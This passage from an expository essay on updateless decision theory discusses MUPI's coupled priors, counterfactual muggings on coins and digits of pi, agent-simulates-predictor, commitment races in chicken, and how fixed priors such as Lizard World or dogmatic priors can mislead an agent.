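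The bound is an average, so the agent may keep deferring indefinitely in histories that the prior considered very unlikely. The bound also holds only because local affineness rules out the worst cases. One such case is a world with a thousand situations where the agent gets a reward only for following one exact policy. Departing from that policy in any single situation changes the chance of a reward from 1 to 0, so the influences of the situations add up to 1,000, and the world cannot be locally affine.

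A locally affine formula can still approximate such a world near the policy the agent expects to follow. But for policies further away, the formula may produce "probabilities" above 1 or below 0. The argument for the bound then fails, and the agent may again treat every choice as a test that was set at the beginning of time. UDT allows priors that include such worlds, so the protection comes from choosing a prior that excludes them.

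### A prior over whole universes

The correlated 10% prior succeeds in the button problem because it links the two presses. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proposes a general source for such links in its framework, MUPI. A MUPI agent has a prior over *universes*, each of which describes the agent's own behaviour and everything it observes, including other agents. When the agent considers an action, it conditions on taking it, which changes the weights of the universes and therefore its predictions about other agents.

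MUPI agents choose evidentially and update on everything they see, so they are not updateless and would refuse to pay in the counterfactual mugging. But they choose one action at a time and depend on beliefs about themselves, so MUPI raises the same question as UDT 1.0 about where good beliefs come from.

Whether choosing one action at a time is safe depends on whether the prior is *coupled*, meaning that learning the agent's policy would reveal something about its environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that an agent with a decoupled prior behaves exactly like an ordinary Bayesian agent that leaves itself out of its world model. Any difference in behaviour from that ordinary agent therefore comes from the coupling.

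The main example is a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. The players are identical but do not know this, and each cares only about the current round. Each initially assigns probability α to the other being an exact copy of itself, and otherwise assumes that the other's policy is drawn independently from some prior over policies.

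Defecting earns one point more against an independent player, whatever that player does, but cooperating earns one point more against a copy, because both then get 2 instead of 1. So a player cooperates when it thinks the other is more likely than not to be a copy.

Suppose α is below one half, so both players begin by defecting. Each round in which they do the same thing is evidence that they are copies. Let m be the prior probability that a randomly drawn policy would have defected in every round so far, given that the other player did too. The probability of a copy is now

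α / (α + (1 − α)m),

which exceeds one half when α is greater than m/(1 + m).

Suppose 5% of policies (by prior weight) never stop defecting against a defector, and half of the remaining weight drops out after each round. If α is 10%, the players think a copy is about 40% likely after three rounds and just over 50% likely after four, so they cooperate from the fifth round onwards. If α is 4%, the probability never rises above about 45%, and they defect forever. They eventually cooperate only if α is above 0.05/1.05, or about 4.8%.

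The same reasoning would help in the button problem, where two players each press a button, share the prizes, and are unsure whether they are copies. The probability that they are copies plays the role of the correlation ρ, and they press green if it is above one half. After a long run of matching red presses, a logical inductor may still not have learned what would follow a green one. A MUPI agent can do better because "the other player is a copy" is a single hypothesis that covers both colours. Matching red presses support this hypothesis, which predicts that green presses would match too. This works only if the prior gives the hypothesis enough weight from the start.

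### What the framework proves and what it assumes

The convergence theorems in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* assume two conditions. The *grain of uncertainty* requires the prior to give every possible history some probability, so that the agent can condition on any action. The *grain of truth* requires the prior to give some weight to the actual universe, including the agent itself. Under these conditions, the agent's predictions converge to the truth. In repeated games where every agent sees all moves, the agents approach a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each agent does what is best given its own beliefs and nothing that happens contradicts them.

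The grain of truth is hard to guarantee because the agent's behaviour depends on its prior. If a designer adds the agent's current policy to the list of hypotheses, the prior changes, and the agent may then follow a different policy that is not on the list. MUPI solves this with a *reflective universal inductor*, a prior over programs that can query that same prior's predictions, such as whether the next bit is more than 50% likely to be a 1.

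Such questions can lead to paradox, since a program could ask what it is predicted to do and then do the opposite. To avoid this, the answer is allowed to be random when the probability exactly equals the threshold in the question. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that a consistent set of answers exists, but does not settle whether there is only one for a given choice of weights. The result applies to an idealized system that no computer could run.

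None of this determines which equilibrium the agents reach. In the prisoner's dilemma example, permanent cooperation and permanent defection are both subjective embedded equilibria, and which one the agents reach depends on α. When agents must also learn what their rewards are, any set of deterministic policies is an equilibrium under some beliefs, so the concept rules out almost nothing. For example, an agent might be convinced that any deviation from its policy would be catastrophic, and so never deviate and never find out that it is wrong.

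A high α therefore needs a different justification, and MUPI bases it on simplicity. Its preferred weights follow the Solomonoff prior, which halves a universe's weight for each extra bit in its shortest description. If a universe contains two identical agents, its description needs to specify the agent only once. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that this prior is always coupled and argues that the shorter description justifies a large α.

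The second step is weaker than the first. Suppose each agent takes 100 bits to describe. A universe with two copies takes about 100 bits and one with two particular different agents about 200, so the universe with copies has far more weight. But there are up to 2¹⁰⁰ candidates for the second agent, and their combined weight can be just as large. α depends roughly on how many bits it takes to say "the same again" compared with "and another one", which varies between description languages. Simplicity also favors "always defect", a very short policy, and the more weight that policy has, the higher α must be for cooperation.

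On average, a coupled prior also predicts at least as well as the decoupled prior made from its separate beliefs about policies and environments. But this average uses the coupled prior's own weights, so someone who doubts the coupling has no reason to accept the comparison.

In another example, an ordinary Bayesian agent doesn't believe in copies but gives probability α to an environment that repeats its move back to it. It starts cooperating under the same condition as before, but only because it falsely believes that its move causes the other player's. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* treats a large α as harder to justify here, because the repeating environment is an ad hoc addition. Nesov made much the same complaint about the beliefs McAllister gave his agent.

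MUPI comes closer than the tiling theorems to deriving good coordination, since its agents can learn from experience that they are alike. But agents that run the same policy are guaranteed to act alike only if they have the same observations. In the original button problem, the agent knows which try it is on, so a single policy could press green on the first try and red on the second. A preference for simplicity may help, because a policy that ignores the try number is shorter than one that uses it. In Dai's problem, the same preference would favour policies that ignore the number on the copy, and those policies earn nothing.

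## Agents that are copied, simulated or inspected

Omega can forecast an agent's choice by running the agent's program or by reasoning about it. Either way, Omega must make assumptions about what the agent has observed and worked out, and these may not match what the agent knows when it chooses. The agent then has to decide which of its own information to use.

### A mugging with a biased coin

Demski and colleagues study this with a version of the counterfactual mugging where the coin is biased and the agent's prior treats every bias as equally likely. Omega flips the coin several times in front of the agent, then makes the flip that decides the payoff. The stakes are again $10 and $100, and on tails Omega has to work out whether the agent would have paid on heads.

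The two versions of the problem differ in which demonstration flips Omega assumes the agent has seen. In Version A, Omega considers what the agent would have done after the flips it actually saw. In Version B, Omega considers every run of flips the agent might have seen, and awards the prize with probability equal to the total probability of the runs after which the agent would have paid. Demski and colleagues assume a UDT 1.1 agent to keep self-coordination problems out of the example.

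For Version A, let h be the probability of heads given the flips the agent saw. Paying is worth −10h + 100(1 − h) = 100 − 110h dollars on average, so the agent should pay if h is below 10/11, or about 91%. With this prior, h is (k + 1)/(n + 2) after k heads in n flips. After ten heads in ten flips, h is 11/12, or about 92%. The agent refuses because paying would lose 83 cents on average. After nine heads and a tail, h is 10/12, and the agent pays because paying gains $8.33 on average.

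A UDT agent gets the same answer from its prior. Before any flips, the probability of ten heads followed by another head is 1/12, and the probability of ten heads followed by a tail is 1/132. A policy of paying after ten heads therefore costs an average of 10/12 of a dollar and brings in an average of 100/132, a loss of about 8 cents. This equals the expected loss of 83 cents after seeing ten heads, multiplied by the 1/11 chance of seeing them.

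In Version B, paying after ten heads also raises the chance of a prize in worlds where the agent saw something else. It raises the total probability of paying by 1/11, which affects the chance of a prize whenever the final flip lands tails, or half the time. The expected gain is ½ × 1/11 × $100, or $4.55. The cost is still 83 cents, so the agent should pay.

Demski and colleagues conclude that in Version B the flips are irrelevant and the agent should treat the coin as fair. This is exactly right if Omega weights each run by its probability given that the final flip lands heads. If Omega uses the prior probabilities, as in the calculation above, the flips still matter slightly. For example, at a price of $60, paying after ten heads would cost $5 and bring in only $4.55, although paying $60 would be a good bet on a fair coin. At $10, the agent pays regardless of the flips it has seen.

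The agent should therefore update on the flips if and only if Omega does. In an intermediate case, Omega holds the first five flips fixed and averages over the last five. An agent that has seen ten heads should then update on only the first five, which gives heads a probability of 6/7, and should pay.

Demski and colleagues generalise this by splitting an expected value into branches, one for each observation o:

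E(u | φ) = Σ p(o | φ) × E(u | φ, o)

Here φ is a statement such as "after ten heads, I pay". If φ has almost no effect on the probabilities of the branches or on the agent's expected utility in the other branches, the comparison depends only on the branch where the agent acts, so the agent chooses as though it had updated. This holds in Version A but not in Version B, where paying after ten heads affects the prize in every branch.

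### Muggings on a mathematical fact

Omega can also use a distant digit of pi instead of a coin, with even standing for heads and odd for tails. Someone who does not yet know what the digit is for can choose its position, so that Omega cannot pick a digit it already knows to be even.

An agent that can't work out the digit assigns a probability of one half to its being even, so paying has an expected value of $45, as with the ordinary coin. An agent that has computed the digit and found it even expects to lose $10 by paying. Calculations now take the place of the demonstration flips, so the agent should presumably use only those that Omega takes into account. But the digit could not have been odd, so Omega has to imagine an impossible result, and the rules don't specify how much of the agent's other mathematical knowledge should change with it.

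In the discussion of *Two Types of Updatelessness*, Demski considers a mugging that turns on whether a large pseudorandom number is prime, and asks how many rules of thumb about primes the agent should use. The number of rules can change whether the agent pays. Suppose Omega asks for $10 if a 20-digit number is composite, and pays $100 if it is prime. The agent should pay if the chance of a prime is above 1/11, or 9.1%. About 2.2% of 20-digit numbers are prime, so an agent that knows only this refuses. Ruling out 2, 3 and 5 as factors raises the chance to about 8.3%, and the agent still refuses. Ruling out 7 as well raises it to about 9.7%, so the agent pays. If the agent then finds that 11 divides the number, it refuses again.

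Demski wants the agent to ignore enough mathematics that it pays, but not so much that it no longer understands the problem and acts at random. He sees no clear line between ignoring enough and ignoring too much.

One commenter tried to make the problem precise using proof lengths. The agent considers only short proofs, Omega considers medium-length proofs that are long enough to trace everything the agent does, and settling the mathematical "coin" takes a long proof. Omega asks for $100 if the coin is true. If it is false, Omega pays $10,000, provided it can prove that the agent pays when the coin is true. The agent looks for short proofs of how much each option yields in each case, and picks the option with the highest total.

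This agent pays. It can find a short proof that paying brings −$100 in one case and $10,000 in the other, a total of $9,900. Refusing could beat this only if Omega rewarded the agent anyway, which requires a medium-length proof that the agent pays when the coin is true. But if the agent refuses, there is also a medium-length proof that it refuses. Together these proofs would prove that the coin is false, which by assumption no medium-length proof can do.

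The commenter saw a serious flaw in this success. Only someone outside the problem knows that the coin is hard to settle. The agent can't rule out a medium-length proof that the coin is false, in which case Omega would reward everybody. It therefore can't work out what refusing would bring, and it pays only because paying is the one option it can evaluate.

Demski replied that an agent using probabilities might guess, from experience or from the assumptions behind cryptography, that the coin's result is hard to compute. The commenter conceded that this might work, and that the agent could then think briefly, choose a successor program, and run it. But this brings back the problem of early beliefs, because an agent that thinks too briefly may choose a terrible successor, and one that thinks too long may have already worked out the coin's result.

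### Whose ignorance should count?

Another commenter on *Two Types of Updatelessness* imagined Omega saying that it would have paid $100 if the second prime number were 4, but only to someone who would hand over $1 if it were not. Almost everyone knows without calculating that the second prime is 3. The commenter suggested that the agent should ask how Omega chose that statement, instead of pretending not to know about primes.

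Demski at first objected that an agent has no reason to adopt Omega's beliefs. The agent would not want to give up $10 for the sake of $1 million in a world it had always thought incredibly unlikely, just because Omega thought that world likely. Demski also thought the problem might be unfair if Omega edits a copy's mind to make it believe the second prime is 4, because no agent can do well in general if Omega can rewrite its beliefs at will.

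He then reconsidered, because the edited copy decides whether the original gets its $1 million, and the original decides, from the copy's point of view, whether the copy gets its prize. This puts them in something like a prisoner's dilemma, and they might bargain even though each considers the other's world absurd. The possibility of a bargain still gives the agent no reason to pay when its own prior makes the request likely and the prize very unlikely.

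The commenter came to agree that the agent probably shouldn't pay over the second prime. It also shouldn't pay an Omega that searches for complicated false statements, even if it can't tell that they are false. But suppose Omega picks true and false statements equally often, and pays $100 on the true ones to anyone who would pay $1 on the false ones. A policy of paying is then worth ½ × $100 − ½ × $1 = $49.50, and an agent following it would pay even when the statement is obviously false. The agent can be certain about the primes and still pay, because the uncertainty is about which statement Omega would pick.

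### When the agent can compute its own forecast

In the usual version of Newcomb's problem, the closed box holds $1 million or nothing, depending on the predictor's forecast, and the second box always holds $1,000. Gary Drescher described a version known as *agent simulates predictor*, in which the predictor is reliable but relies on a general understanding of the agent's decision-making and computing power, while the agent can simulate the predictor in full.

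Let r be the probability that the closed box is full if the agent takes only that box, and s the probability that it is full if the agent takes both. Taking one box is better if r exceeds s by more than 0.001. An agent that hasn't computed the forecast can easily believe this. Once it has computed the forecast, r and s are equal, both 1 or both 0, and taking the second box is worth an extra $1,000. The predictor can foresee this without simulating the agent in detail. It expects the agent to take both boxes and leaves the closed one empty, so the agent gets $1,000, while an agent with less computing power might have got $1 million.

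*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* works through two formal cases, using Peano arithmetic and ZFC (the standard axioms of set theory). ZFC is stronger and can prove that everything Peano arithmetic proves is true. In both cases, the agent looks for a proof that one of its options brings $1,001,000, then $1 million, then $1,000, then nothing, and takes the first option for which it finds one.

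- *The agent succeeds.* The predictor searches all proofs in Peano arithmetic, and the agent searches ZFC proofs up to a certain length. ZFC has a short proof that the agent takes one box exactly when Peano arithmetic proves that it does. The agent can therefore prove that taking one box means the box is full. It takes one box and gets $1 million.
- *The agent fails.* The two swap systems, so the agent searches all proofs in Peano arithmetic and the predictor has the limited search in ZFC. If the box were full, the agent could trace the predictor's calculation, prove that taking both boxes brings $1,001,000, and take both. If the box is empty, it can prove that taking both brings $1,000 and finds nothing better, so it again takes both. The predictor proves all this and leaves the box empty.

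Stronger axioms help the agent when it succeeds, and unlimited searching hurts it when it fails. A commenter on the post observed that the failing agent can't prove that the predictor's system is consistent, so it might be right to take both boxes, but still found it worrying that the agent proves that taking one box brings nothing rather than $1 million.

Some readers thought the problem was rigged. They argued that if the forecast does not depend on what the agent does, the predictor might as well be a rock, and anyone should take both boxes from a rock. The reply is that the predictor makes its forecast by reasoning about the agent, so it would have expected an agent that habitually ignored computed forecasts to take one box.

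Computing the forecast does no harm as long as the agent doesn't act on it, and the agent could even prove that acting on long proofs leaves it with only $1,000. But the proof-based versions of UDT have no rule for disregarding a proof the agent has found. They are updateless about observations but fully updateful about mathematics. To get the $1 million, the agent would have to choose using the beliefs it held before it computed the forecast, much as it ignores the demonstration flips in Version B.

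A weaker player can exploit the same habit. *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner’s Dilemma* quotes a game that Vladimir Slepnev described in 2011. A human and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player is paid the number they wrote. Otherwise, both get nothing. The agent can simulate the human. A human who knows this can write 9, because the agent will foresee the 9 and find that its best reply is 1.

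### Gains with and without a gamble

Demski separates these problems in *Two Types of Updatelessness*. In the agent-simulates-predictor problem, an agent that chooses from its earlier beliefs does better in the situation it is actually in. He calls this "all-upside" updatelessness. In the counterfactual mugging, the agent that pays gets nothing back, and the gain goes to another possible self that it no longer believes in. He calls this "mixed-upside" because whether the deal is good depends entirely on the prior.

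For example, paying Omega gains $45 on average if the probability of heads is 50%, but loses $4.50 on average if it is 95%. The agent-simulates-predictor problem doesn't depend on a probability like this. As long as the predictor correctly predicts the agent's choice, an agent that takes one box gets $1 million and an agent that takes both gets $1,000.

One commenter replied that the gains go to a different possible self in both problems. An agent that has computed the forecast and knows the closed box is empty gets nothing if it takes only that box. According to the commenter, the problems differ because an agent that would take one box even then never faces an empty box, whereas an agent that pays Omega still exists and is $10 poorer. Demski agreed, and said that all-upside commitments rule out possible worlds in a way that is certain to be an improvement, while mixed-upside commitments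 rule them out as a gamble.

This matters for logical uncertainty because nobody knows what an agent's "real" prior over mathematics should be. An agent doesn't need to know that to make a choice that is good however the probabilities shift. Demski therefore suggested using two mechanisms, one with strong guarantees for the all-upside cases and a rougher one for the rest. Some decision theories already get the gains in the all-upside cases but not in the rest. He thought it unlikely that any natural theory would get the gains in the rest but not in the all-upside cases.

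Another commenter rejected the distinction because an agent that is updateless only in the all-upside cases would, before meeting Omega, want to rewrite itself so that it would pay. The commenter saw no point in studying theories that an AI would soon abandon. Demski acknowledged that this was a strong objection, but replied that full updatelessness may be impossible to combine with logical induction, in which case part of the original aim has to be relaxed. He later said that he still used the distinction in his thinking but that it had not yet led to significant results.

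### Copies that have grown apart

Omega's simulation usually starts from the agent's own program and beliefs. Two copies of an agent may start out identical and then have different experiences or different amounts of computing power. They still share a program and a goal but no longer run the same calculation.

Suppose two copies must each say whether a distant digit of pi is even or odd, without communicating. If their answers match, each gets $10, plus a $2 bonus if the answer is correct. One copy is fast enough to compute the digit and the other isn't. Before they separate, they expect the slow copy to say "even" by default. If the fast copy also says "even" regardless of what it computes, each expects $10 + ½ × $2 = $11. If the fast copy gives the correct answer instead, their answers match only half the time, and each expects ½ × $12 = $6.

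The fast copy should therefore base its choice on the beliefs that both copies still share, which don't include the digit. In other decisions, it can still use what it computed. If someone offers it a private bet on the digit, a policy that uses the computed answer for the bet and says "even" in the joint game is better than one that never uses the answer.

Nesov considers UDT a poor general method for this kind of coordination, because it resembles getting cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma by using identical players. Even in simple problems, instances may have different amounts of computing power, so designers have to track how much each one has computed to keep their choices coordinated. The instances may also be working on unrelated problems and have no need to match each other's calculations.

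Nesov suggested that an agent's instances should share a fixed definition of what they value, and otherwise coordinate as unrelated agents would. The definition would have to make sense in very different worlds, even to an instance that did not know their physical laws. It would also have to keep each instance caring about what happens in the other worlds. He thought either requirement was manageable on its own but said he was "utterly confused" about how to meet both. A reader asked how he knew that unrelated agents could cooperate so widely.

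A related suggestion on the forum keeps the updateless approach but treats forgetting as choosing which agent to follow. Each copy imagines a more ignorant agent that both copies can model, works out which policy that agent would choose, and carries out its own part. In the pi game, this could be the agent as it was just before the separation. The imagined agent must know little enough for the slow copy to reproduce its reasoning, but enough to work out a sensible policy. The copies also have to choose this agent without first looking at what it recommends, because otherwise the fast copy could switch to a better-informed agent whenever it disliked the answer.

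### Agents that never shared a prior

Unrelated agents have no moment of separation to go back to. In *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, Demski compares two UDT agents to people who must write their decisions on slips of paper at the same time, without seeing what the other writes. Agents that follow other theories may also have to move simultaneously, but they can use past experience to predict each other, whereas a UDT agent chooses its policy before taking experience into account.

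We can reasonably assume that instances of one agent share a prior, but Demski sees no reason to assume that different agents do. People's beliefs often agree because they have spent a long time learning about the same world. If they set aside what they have learned, they lose that source of agreement. He relates this to moral theories in which people agree on rules from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in society. If two agents each step behind their own veil, neither can see which veil the other has chosen.

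The game of chicken shows how this can go wrong. Two drivers head towards each other. If both swerve, each gets a payoff of 3. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 5. If neither swerves, each gets −10.

Suppose a driver can commit to going straight before thinking any further, and believes the other would then swerve with probability d. Committing is worth 5d − 10(1 − d) = 15d − 10. If a driver who waits expects the other to commit, and therefore expects to swerve and get 1, committing is better when d is above 11/15, or about 73%. If both drivers put d at 80%, each expects 2 from committing, so both commit and crash. If one puts it at 80% and the other at 60%, only the first commits, so the first gets 5 and the second gets 1. A single UDT 1.1 agent controlling both cars for their joint benefit would compare pairs of moves and never choose the crash.

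A UDT agent gains by deciding early against an opponent that simply responds to its policy. Demski says that a UDT agent wants the option of moving first in every game, and that two such agents end up in "a race to make the most uninformed decision". Each also has less time to choose a whole policy, which is harder than choosing one action.

### Deciding what information should count

Martín Soto, who worked with Demski on UDT for agents with limited computing power, argues that no amendment can fully remove this difficulty. An agent that lets its action depend on some piece of information, such as the other driver's move, can respond well to whatever it learns. But if a driver is known to swerve whenever the other goes straight, the other has a reason to go straight. An agent that ignores the information can't be exploited this way, but it may crash. According to Soto, no rule that is independent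 of the agent's beliefs can determine which is better. The agent has to choose based on its prior, and agents with different priors may make incompatible choices.

Even thinking about the other driver can count as learning, because it is a rough simulation of them. Soto argues that learning everything first and then deciding which information to use only moves the problem to that later decision. If the decision depends on everything the agent has learned, others can exploit that, and if it doesn't, the agent is being updateless again.

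The conflict disappears when the agent can foresee how it will use a piece of information. For instance, if a digit of pi will matter only in a quiz and in Omega's mugging, the agent can plan to use the digit in the quiz and ignore it when Omega asks for money. But agents usually don't know in advance which situations they will meet, or even what they might learn.

Soto was writing about whether highly capable AI systems would coordinate well with one another, and Yudkowsky objected to Soto's description of updatelessness. In Yudkowsky's view, an updateless agent never needs to fear information or avoid learning, because reacting to what it learns as its past self would have wanted stops the information from harming it. Soto agreed, and said that his picture of an agent "scared" to learn had been a caricature. But the agent must still decide from its prior which actions may depend on which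 information, and Soto had seen no convincing argument that different agents' priors would lead them to compatible decisions.

Another reader proposed that an agent should update on calculations but not on observations. Such an agent would never have a reason to avoid thinking. It would lose money in logical muggings, but the reader thought these would be rare and that the agent could sometimes make up for the losses by binding itself in advance. Soto doubted that learning by calculation can be sharply separated from learning by observation. He also pointed out that other agents might not respect the distinction, and that an agent has to choose its binding commitments before it has thought much about them. The reader was willing to accept some losses, but these would include agent simulates predictor, where the agent updates on a calculation and gets $1,000 instead of $1 million.

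Another objection was that updateless agents can't really race, because each only discovers the decision its program was always going to produce. Soto answered that neither agent knows the result in advance. An agent that is still deliberating may believe that committing now makes the other more likely to give way, and so decide to stop thinking and commit.

One reader thought that an agent should resist bullies. If it learns that the other driver has committed to going straight, it should still go straight often enough that the other driver would have done better to cooperate. With the payoffs above, if the agent goes straight with probability x, a bully gets 5 − 15x on average. This is less than the 3 for cooperating when x is above 2/15, or about 13%. At that threshold, the agent gets about −0.47 on average against a bully it fails to deter, instead of the 1 it would get by giving way.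 If deterred bullies swerve and both drivers get 3, the policy beats always giving way only if it deters more than about 42% of bullies.

That percentage is again a belief the agent must hold before it meets anyone. Soto shared the reader's sense of fairness but asked why the other agent should accept it, since that agent might instead commit to punishing standards of fairness that differ from its own. Another participant thought the problem came from game theory, not updatelessness, because no theory can turn a multiplayer game into a single-player problem. Soto largely agreed. He granted that real agents, which need to cope with only some of the possible priors and opponents, might still find ways of thinking about each other that are safe in practice.

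## How a fixed prior can defeat the agent

A UDT 1.1 agent that has no rivals and whose instances all agree perfectly can still do badly if its prior gives the wrong weights to possible worlds. The agent never revises those weights, so it can keep losing money long after it has seen the evidence against its prior.

### The same coin every week

Demski gives two examples in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024). The first begins as an ordinary counterfactual mugging with Nesov's stakes. The coin lands tails, Omega asks for $100, and the agent pays. A week later, Omega asks for another $100 and explains that it is still using the same flip. Omega will come back every week forever. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have simulated the agent on tails and paid $10,000 for every week in which the simulated agent handed over $100.

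A UDT agent pays every time. Under its prior, each payment is worth the same $4,950 as in a single mugging, and nothing that happens from one week to the next changes this. After a hundred weeks the agent has lost $10,000, but its prior values the policy of paying for those weeks at $495,000. Paying only in some weeks would be worth less, so the best policy is to pay forever. (Demski assumes that the value of money is linear and that the agent discounts the future, which keeps the totals finite.)

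If Omega flipped a new coin each week, almost anyone who kept paying would soon be far ahead. But with a single flip, an agent who gets tails pays for life and receives nothing. Demski suspects that many readers would pay willingly at first and feel foolish by the hundredth week. For those who would still pay, he replaces the coin with a binary digit of pi, so that the world where the agent profits is logically impossible.

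Several readers were not persuaded by the example. Dai thought UDT's behaviour seemed fine. Others pointed out that the example resembles a single mugging with a recurring payment, so anyone who accepts the original argument has little reason to stop paying. One reader would always pay on the coin but leaned towards never paying on the digit of pi, because a different digit would conflict with other things they knew. Demski later agreed that the example only persuades people who already share his doubts. The agent has made no mistake by UDT's own standard, since the prior was right about the coin.

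### Lizard World

In the repeated mugging, the prior comes from the description of the problem, where the coin is fair, Omega is reliable, and nothing else matters. Demski argues that a realistic agent would instead start with a broad prior, learn about its surroundings, and eventually gather strong evidence that it was facing Omega. Under UDT, it would then pay only if no other possibility in its prior outweighed the gain.

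His second example describes such a possibility. Suppose the prior gives the agent a 50% chance of ending up on Earth and a 50% chance of Lizard World, where the lizards value updateful behaviour for its own sake. They reward the agent if its policy on Earth matches what an updating agent would do. They have to make an exception for their own offer, because refusing Omega on Earth to earn a reward in another world is itself an updateless choice.

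Let q be the prior probability of Lizard World and R the reward. The agent compares:

- paying Omega: (1 − q) × $4,950
- refusing: q × R

It refuses if the reward R is above $4,950 × (1 − q)/q. This threshold is $4,950 if q is 50%, $490,050 if q is 1%, and about $4.95 million if q is 0.1%.

No-mega, the imagined being who pays people for refusing Omega, upsets the calculation in the same way. But the lizards reward a general way of making decisions, so they can affect every choice where updating would make a difference. If the agent expects a hundred muggings on separate coins and q is 50%, a single reward for refusing all of them has to exceed $495,000. If the lizards reward each refusal separately, each reward still has to exceed $4,950.

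### Why seeing Earth does not help

An agent on Earth has overwhelming evidence that it is not in Lizard World. If it updated on that evidence but kept the coin's probability at one half, it would pay Omega. A UDT agent has the same evidence, but its policy for Earth also determines what it would get from the lizards. It therefore weights the lizards' reward by the full prior probability of Lizard World, just as it still counts Omega's $10,000 after seeing tails.

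UDT agents can still learn in many other cases. In the discussion of Demski's essay, he and cousin_it considered an agent that doesn't yet know whether puppies or rainbows are valuable. It gives each possibility a 50% chance and will find out before it makes anything. It can produce 90 points' worth of puppies if puppies are valuable, or 100 points' worth of rainbows if rainbows are. Always making puppies has an expected value of 45, and always making rainbows has one of 50. Making whichever turns out to be valuable has an expected value of 95, so a UDT agent acts on what it learns.

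Now suppose that each hypothesis also assigns value to what the agent makes in the world where the other hypothesis is true. Demski calls such hypotheses "nosy neighbors". The policies are now worth:

- always puppies: ½ × (90 + 90) = 90
- always rainbows: ½ × (100 + 100) = 100
- whichever turns out to be valuable: ½ × 90 + ½ × 100 = 95

The agent makes rainbows even after learning it is in the puppy world. Lizard World is nosy in the same way, because what the agent receives there depends on what it does on Earth.

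cousin_it doubted that such hypotheses made sense. It would be odd, for instance, to believe that the left envelope contains $100 even in the world where the right one does. Demski replied that one world can contain facts about another, such as the results of a computation that models it, and that payoffs can depend on those facts. His argument also doesn't require these hypotheses to be sensible, since a broad prior contains a lot of nonsense.

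### Broad priors and unlimited rewards

An agent that has to learn which world it is in needs a prior broad enough to include that world, and a prior that broad will also include many strange worlds, such as Lizard World. A sensible prior would give Lizard World less than a 50% chance. The Solomonoff prior, for example, halves a world's weight for each extra bit needed to describe it, so a Lizard World that takes 20 more bits to describe than Earth gets about a millionth of Earth's weight. The reward then has to exceed about $5.2 billion to make the agent refuse Omega.

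But the size of a reward can grow much faster than the length of its description. Changing "10" to "10^100" adds four characters. At eight bits per character, this divides the weight of the hypothesis by about 4 billion while multiplying the reward by 10⁹⁹. If rewards have no upper limit, no fixed penalty on longer descriptions can offset this growth.

Unlimited rewards also cause trouble outside the lizard example. De Blanc (2009) shows in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* that an agent with a Solomonoff-like prior cannot use expected utility to choose between policies if its utility function is computable, unbounded above and dependent only on what the agent perceives. He suggests several ways to avoid this, including a smaller set of hypotheses, but thinks the simplest may be to bound utility.

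Bounding the value of rewards would also limit Lizard World's influence on the agent's decision. If no reward can be worth more than $1 million, Lizard World cannot outweigh Omega's offer unless its prior probability is above about 0.49%. With a bound of $1 billion, the threshold falls to about one in 202,000. A bound protects the agent from any single improbable world, but many such worlds could still outweigh the offer together.

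One reader objected that for every world that rewards refusal, there may be another that punishes it, so the two could cancel out and only the difference matters. Suppose the worlds that reward refusal have a probability of 0.1% and those that punish it 0.09%, with rewards and punishments of the same size. The agent then refuses only if the reward is above about $49.4 million, ten times the earlier threshold. Demski admitted that he had overstated his case, but he didn't expect everything to cancel. He still thought that a broad prior not designed to avoid this problem would often make an agent respond more to imaginary worlds than to what it knows about its own world.

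### Do updating agents have the same problem?

Dai replied that ordinary Bayesian agents can be misled in the same way. Suppose an agent's prior assigns a high probability to a god who never intervenes in the world but rewards people after death for not eating apples. The agent may avoid apples all its life, and nothing it observes will change its mind. Dai asked how this differed in principle from refusing Omega for the sake of a reward in another branch.

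A theorem about AIXI supports him. AIXI is an idealised agent that updates on everything it sees and maximises expected reward under a Solomonoff-like prior. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Leike and Hutter show how to construct a "dogmatic prior" for any computable policy. The prior gives some weight to every computable environment, but it gives most of the weight to one that behaves normally until the agent departs from the policy and then gives the agent zero reward forever. They call this outcome hell. While the agent follows the policy, it sees exactly what it would see if hell did not exist, so its belief in hell stays the same.

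For example, suppose rewards range from 0 to 1 and the agent assigns hell a 90% probability. Departing from the policy would yield an average reward of 0.8 if there is no hell, so its expected value is 0.08. The agent will keep following any policy that it expects to yield more than this, and it will never find out that 0.8 was available. So neither a broad prior nor constant updating guarantees that an agent learns to act well.

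Demski accepted the comparison but thought UDT was significantly worse off. An updating agent has several defences:

- Evidence can lower the probability of a strange hypothesis.
- A simplicity prior can penalise hypotheses that need elaborate descriptions.
- A designer can correct the agent's estimates of how much its options are worth.

He argued that none of these would remove Lizard World from a UDT agent's calculation. Neither evidence nor the designer's feedback changes the prior. Simplicity may not count much against the lizards either, because they could reward the same behaviour in many worlds, and their description would not have to single out Earth.

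The first defence does not work against Dai's god, who leaves no evidence while the agent is alive. In that example, updating agents and UDT agents are equally badly off. But an updating agent only has to worry about strange hypotheses that fit everything it has seen, while a UDT agent also has to worry about hypotheses its observations contradict, if under them its behaviour in the actual world is rewarded or punished.

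Exploration can help with the dogmatic prior but not with Lizard World. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* notes that methods such as Thompson sampling can reduce AIXI's problem. Under Thompson sampling, an agent picks a hypothesis at random, according to its current probabilities, and acts on it for a while. An agent with the dogmatic prior would sometimes act as though hell did not exist and, if it was right, learn that from experience. A UDT agent could learn this too, because its actions after surviving the experiment have no effect in a world where it would not have survived. But its behaviour on Earth would still matter in Lizard World, whatever experiments it ran.

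### Can a reasonable prior exclude such worlds?

Dai also suggested that a reasonable prior would give these gods a low probability. He wasn't sure that priors are purely subjective, and he thought that working out what they should contain was part of philosophy. If he is right, the problem in Lizard World comes from a bad prior rather than from UDT.

The agent will keep paying Omega only if the rewards for refusing, each multiplied by its probability, add up to less than the expected gain on Earth, so a low probability alone is not enough. A prior can meet this condition if rewards have a limit, or if their probability falls quickly enough as they get larger. An imaginary critic in Demski's essay objects to building such a limit into the prior. The critic argues that unless there is some reason why reality limits these connections between worlds, the designer is just telling the agent to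 be deluded. Demski concedes, for the sake of argument, that reality does not forbid Lizard Worlds.

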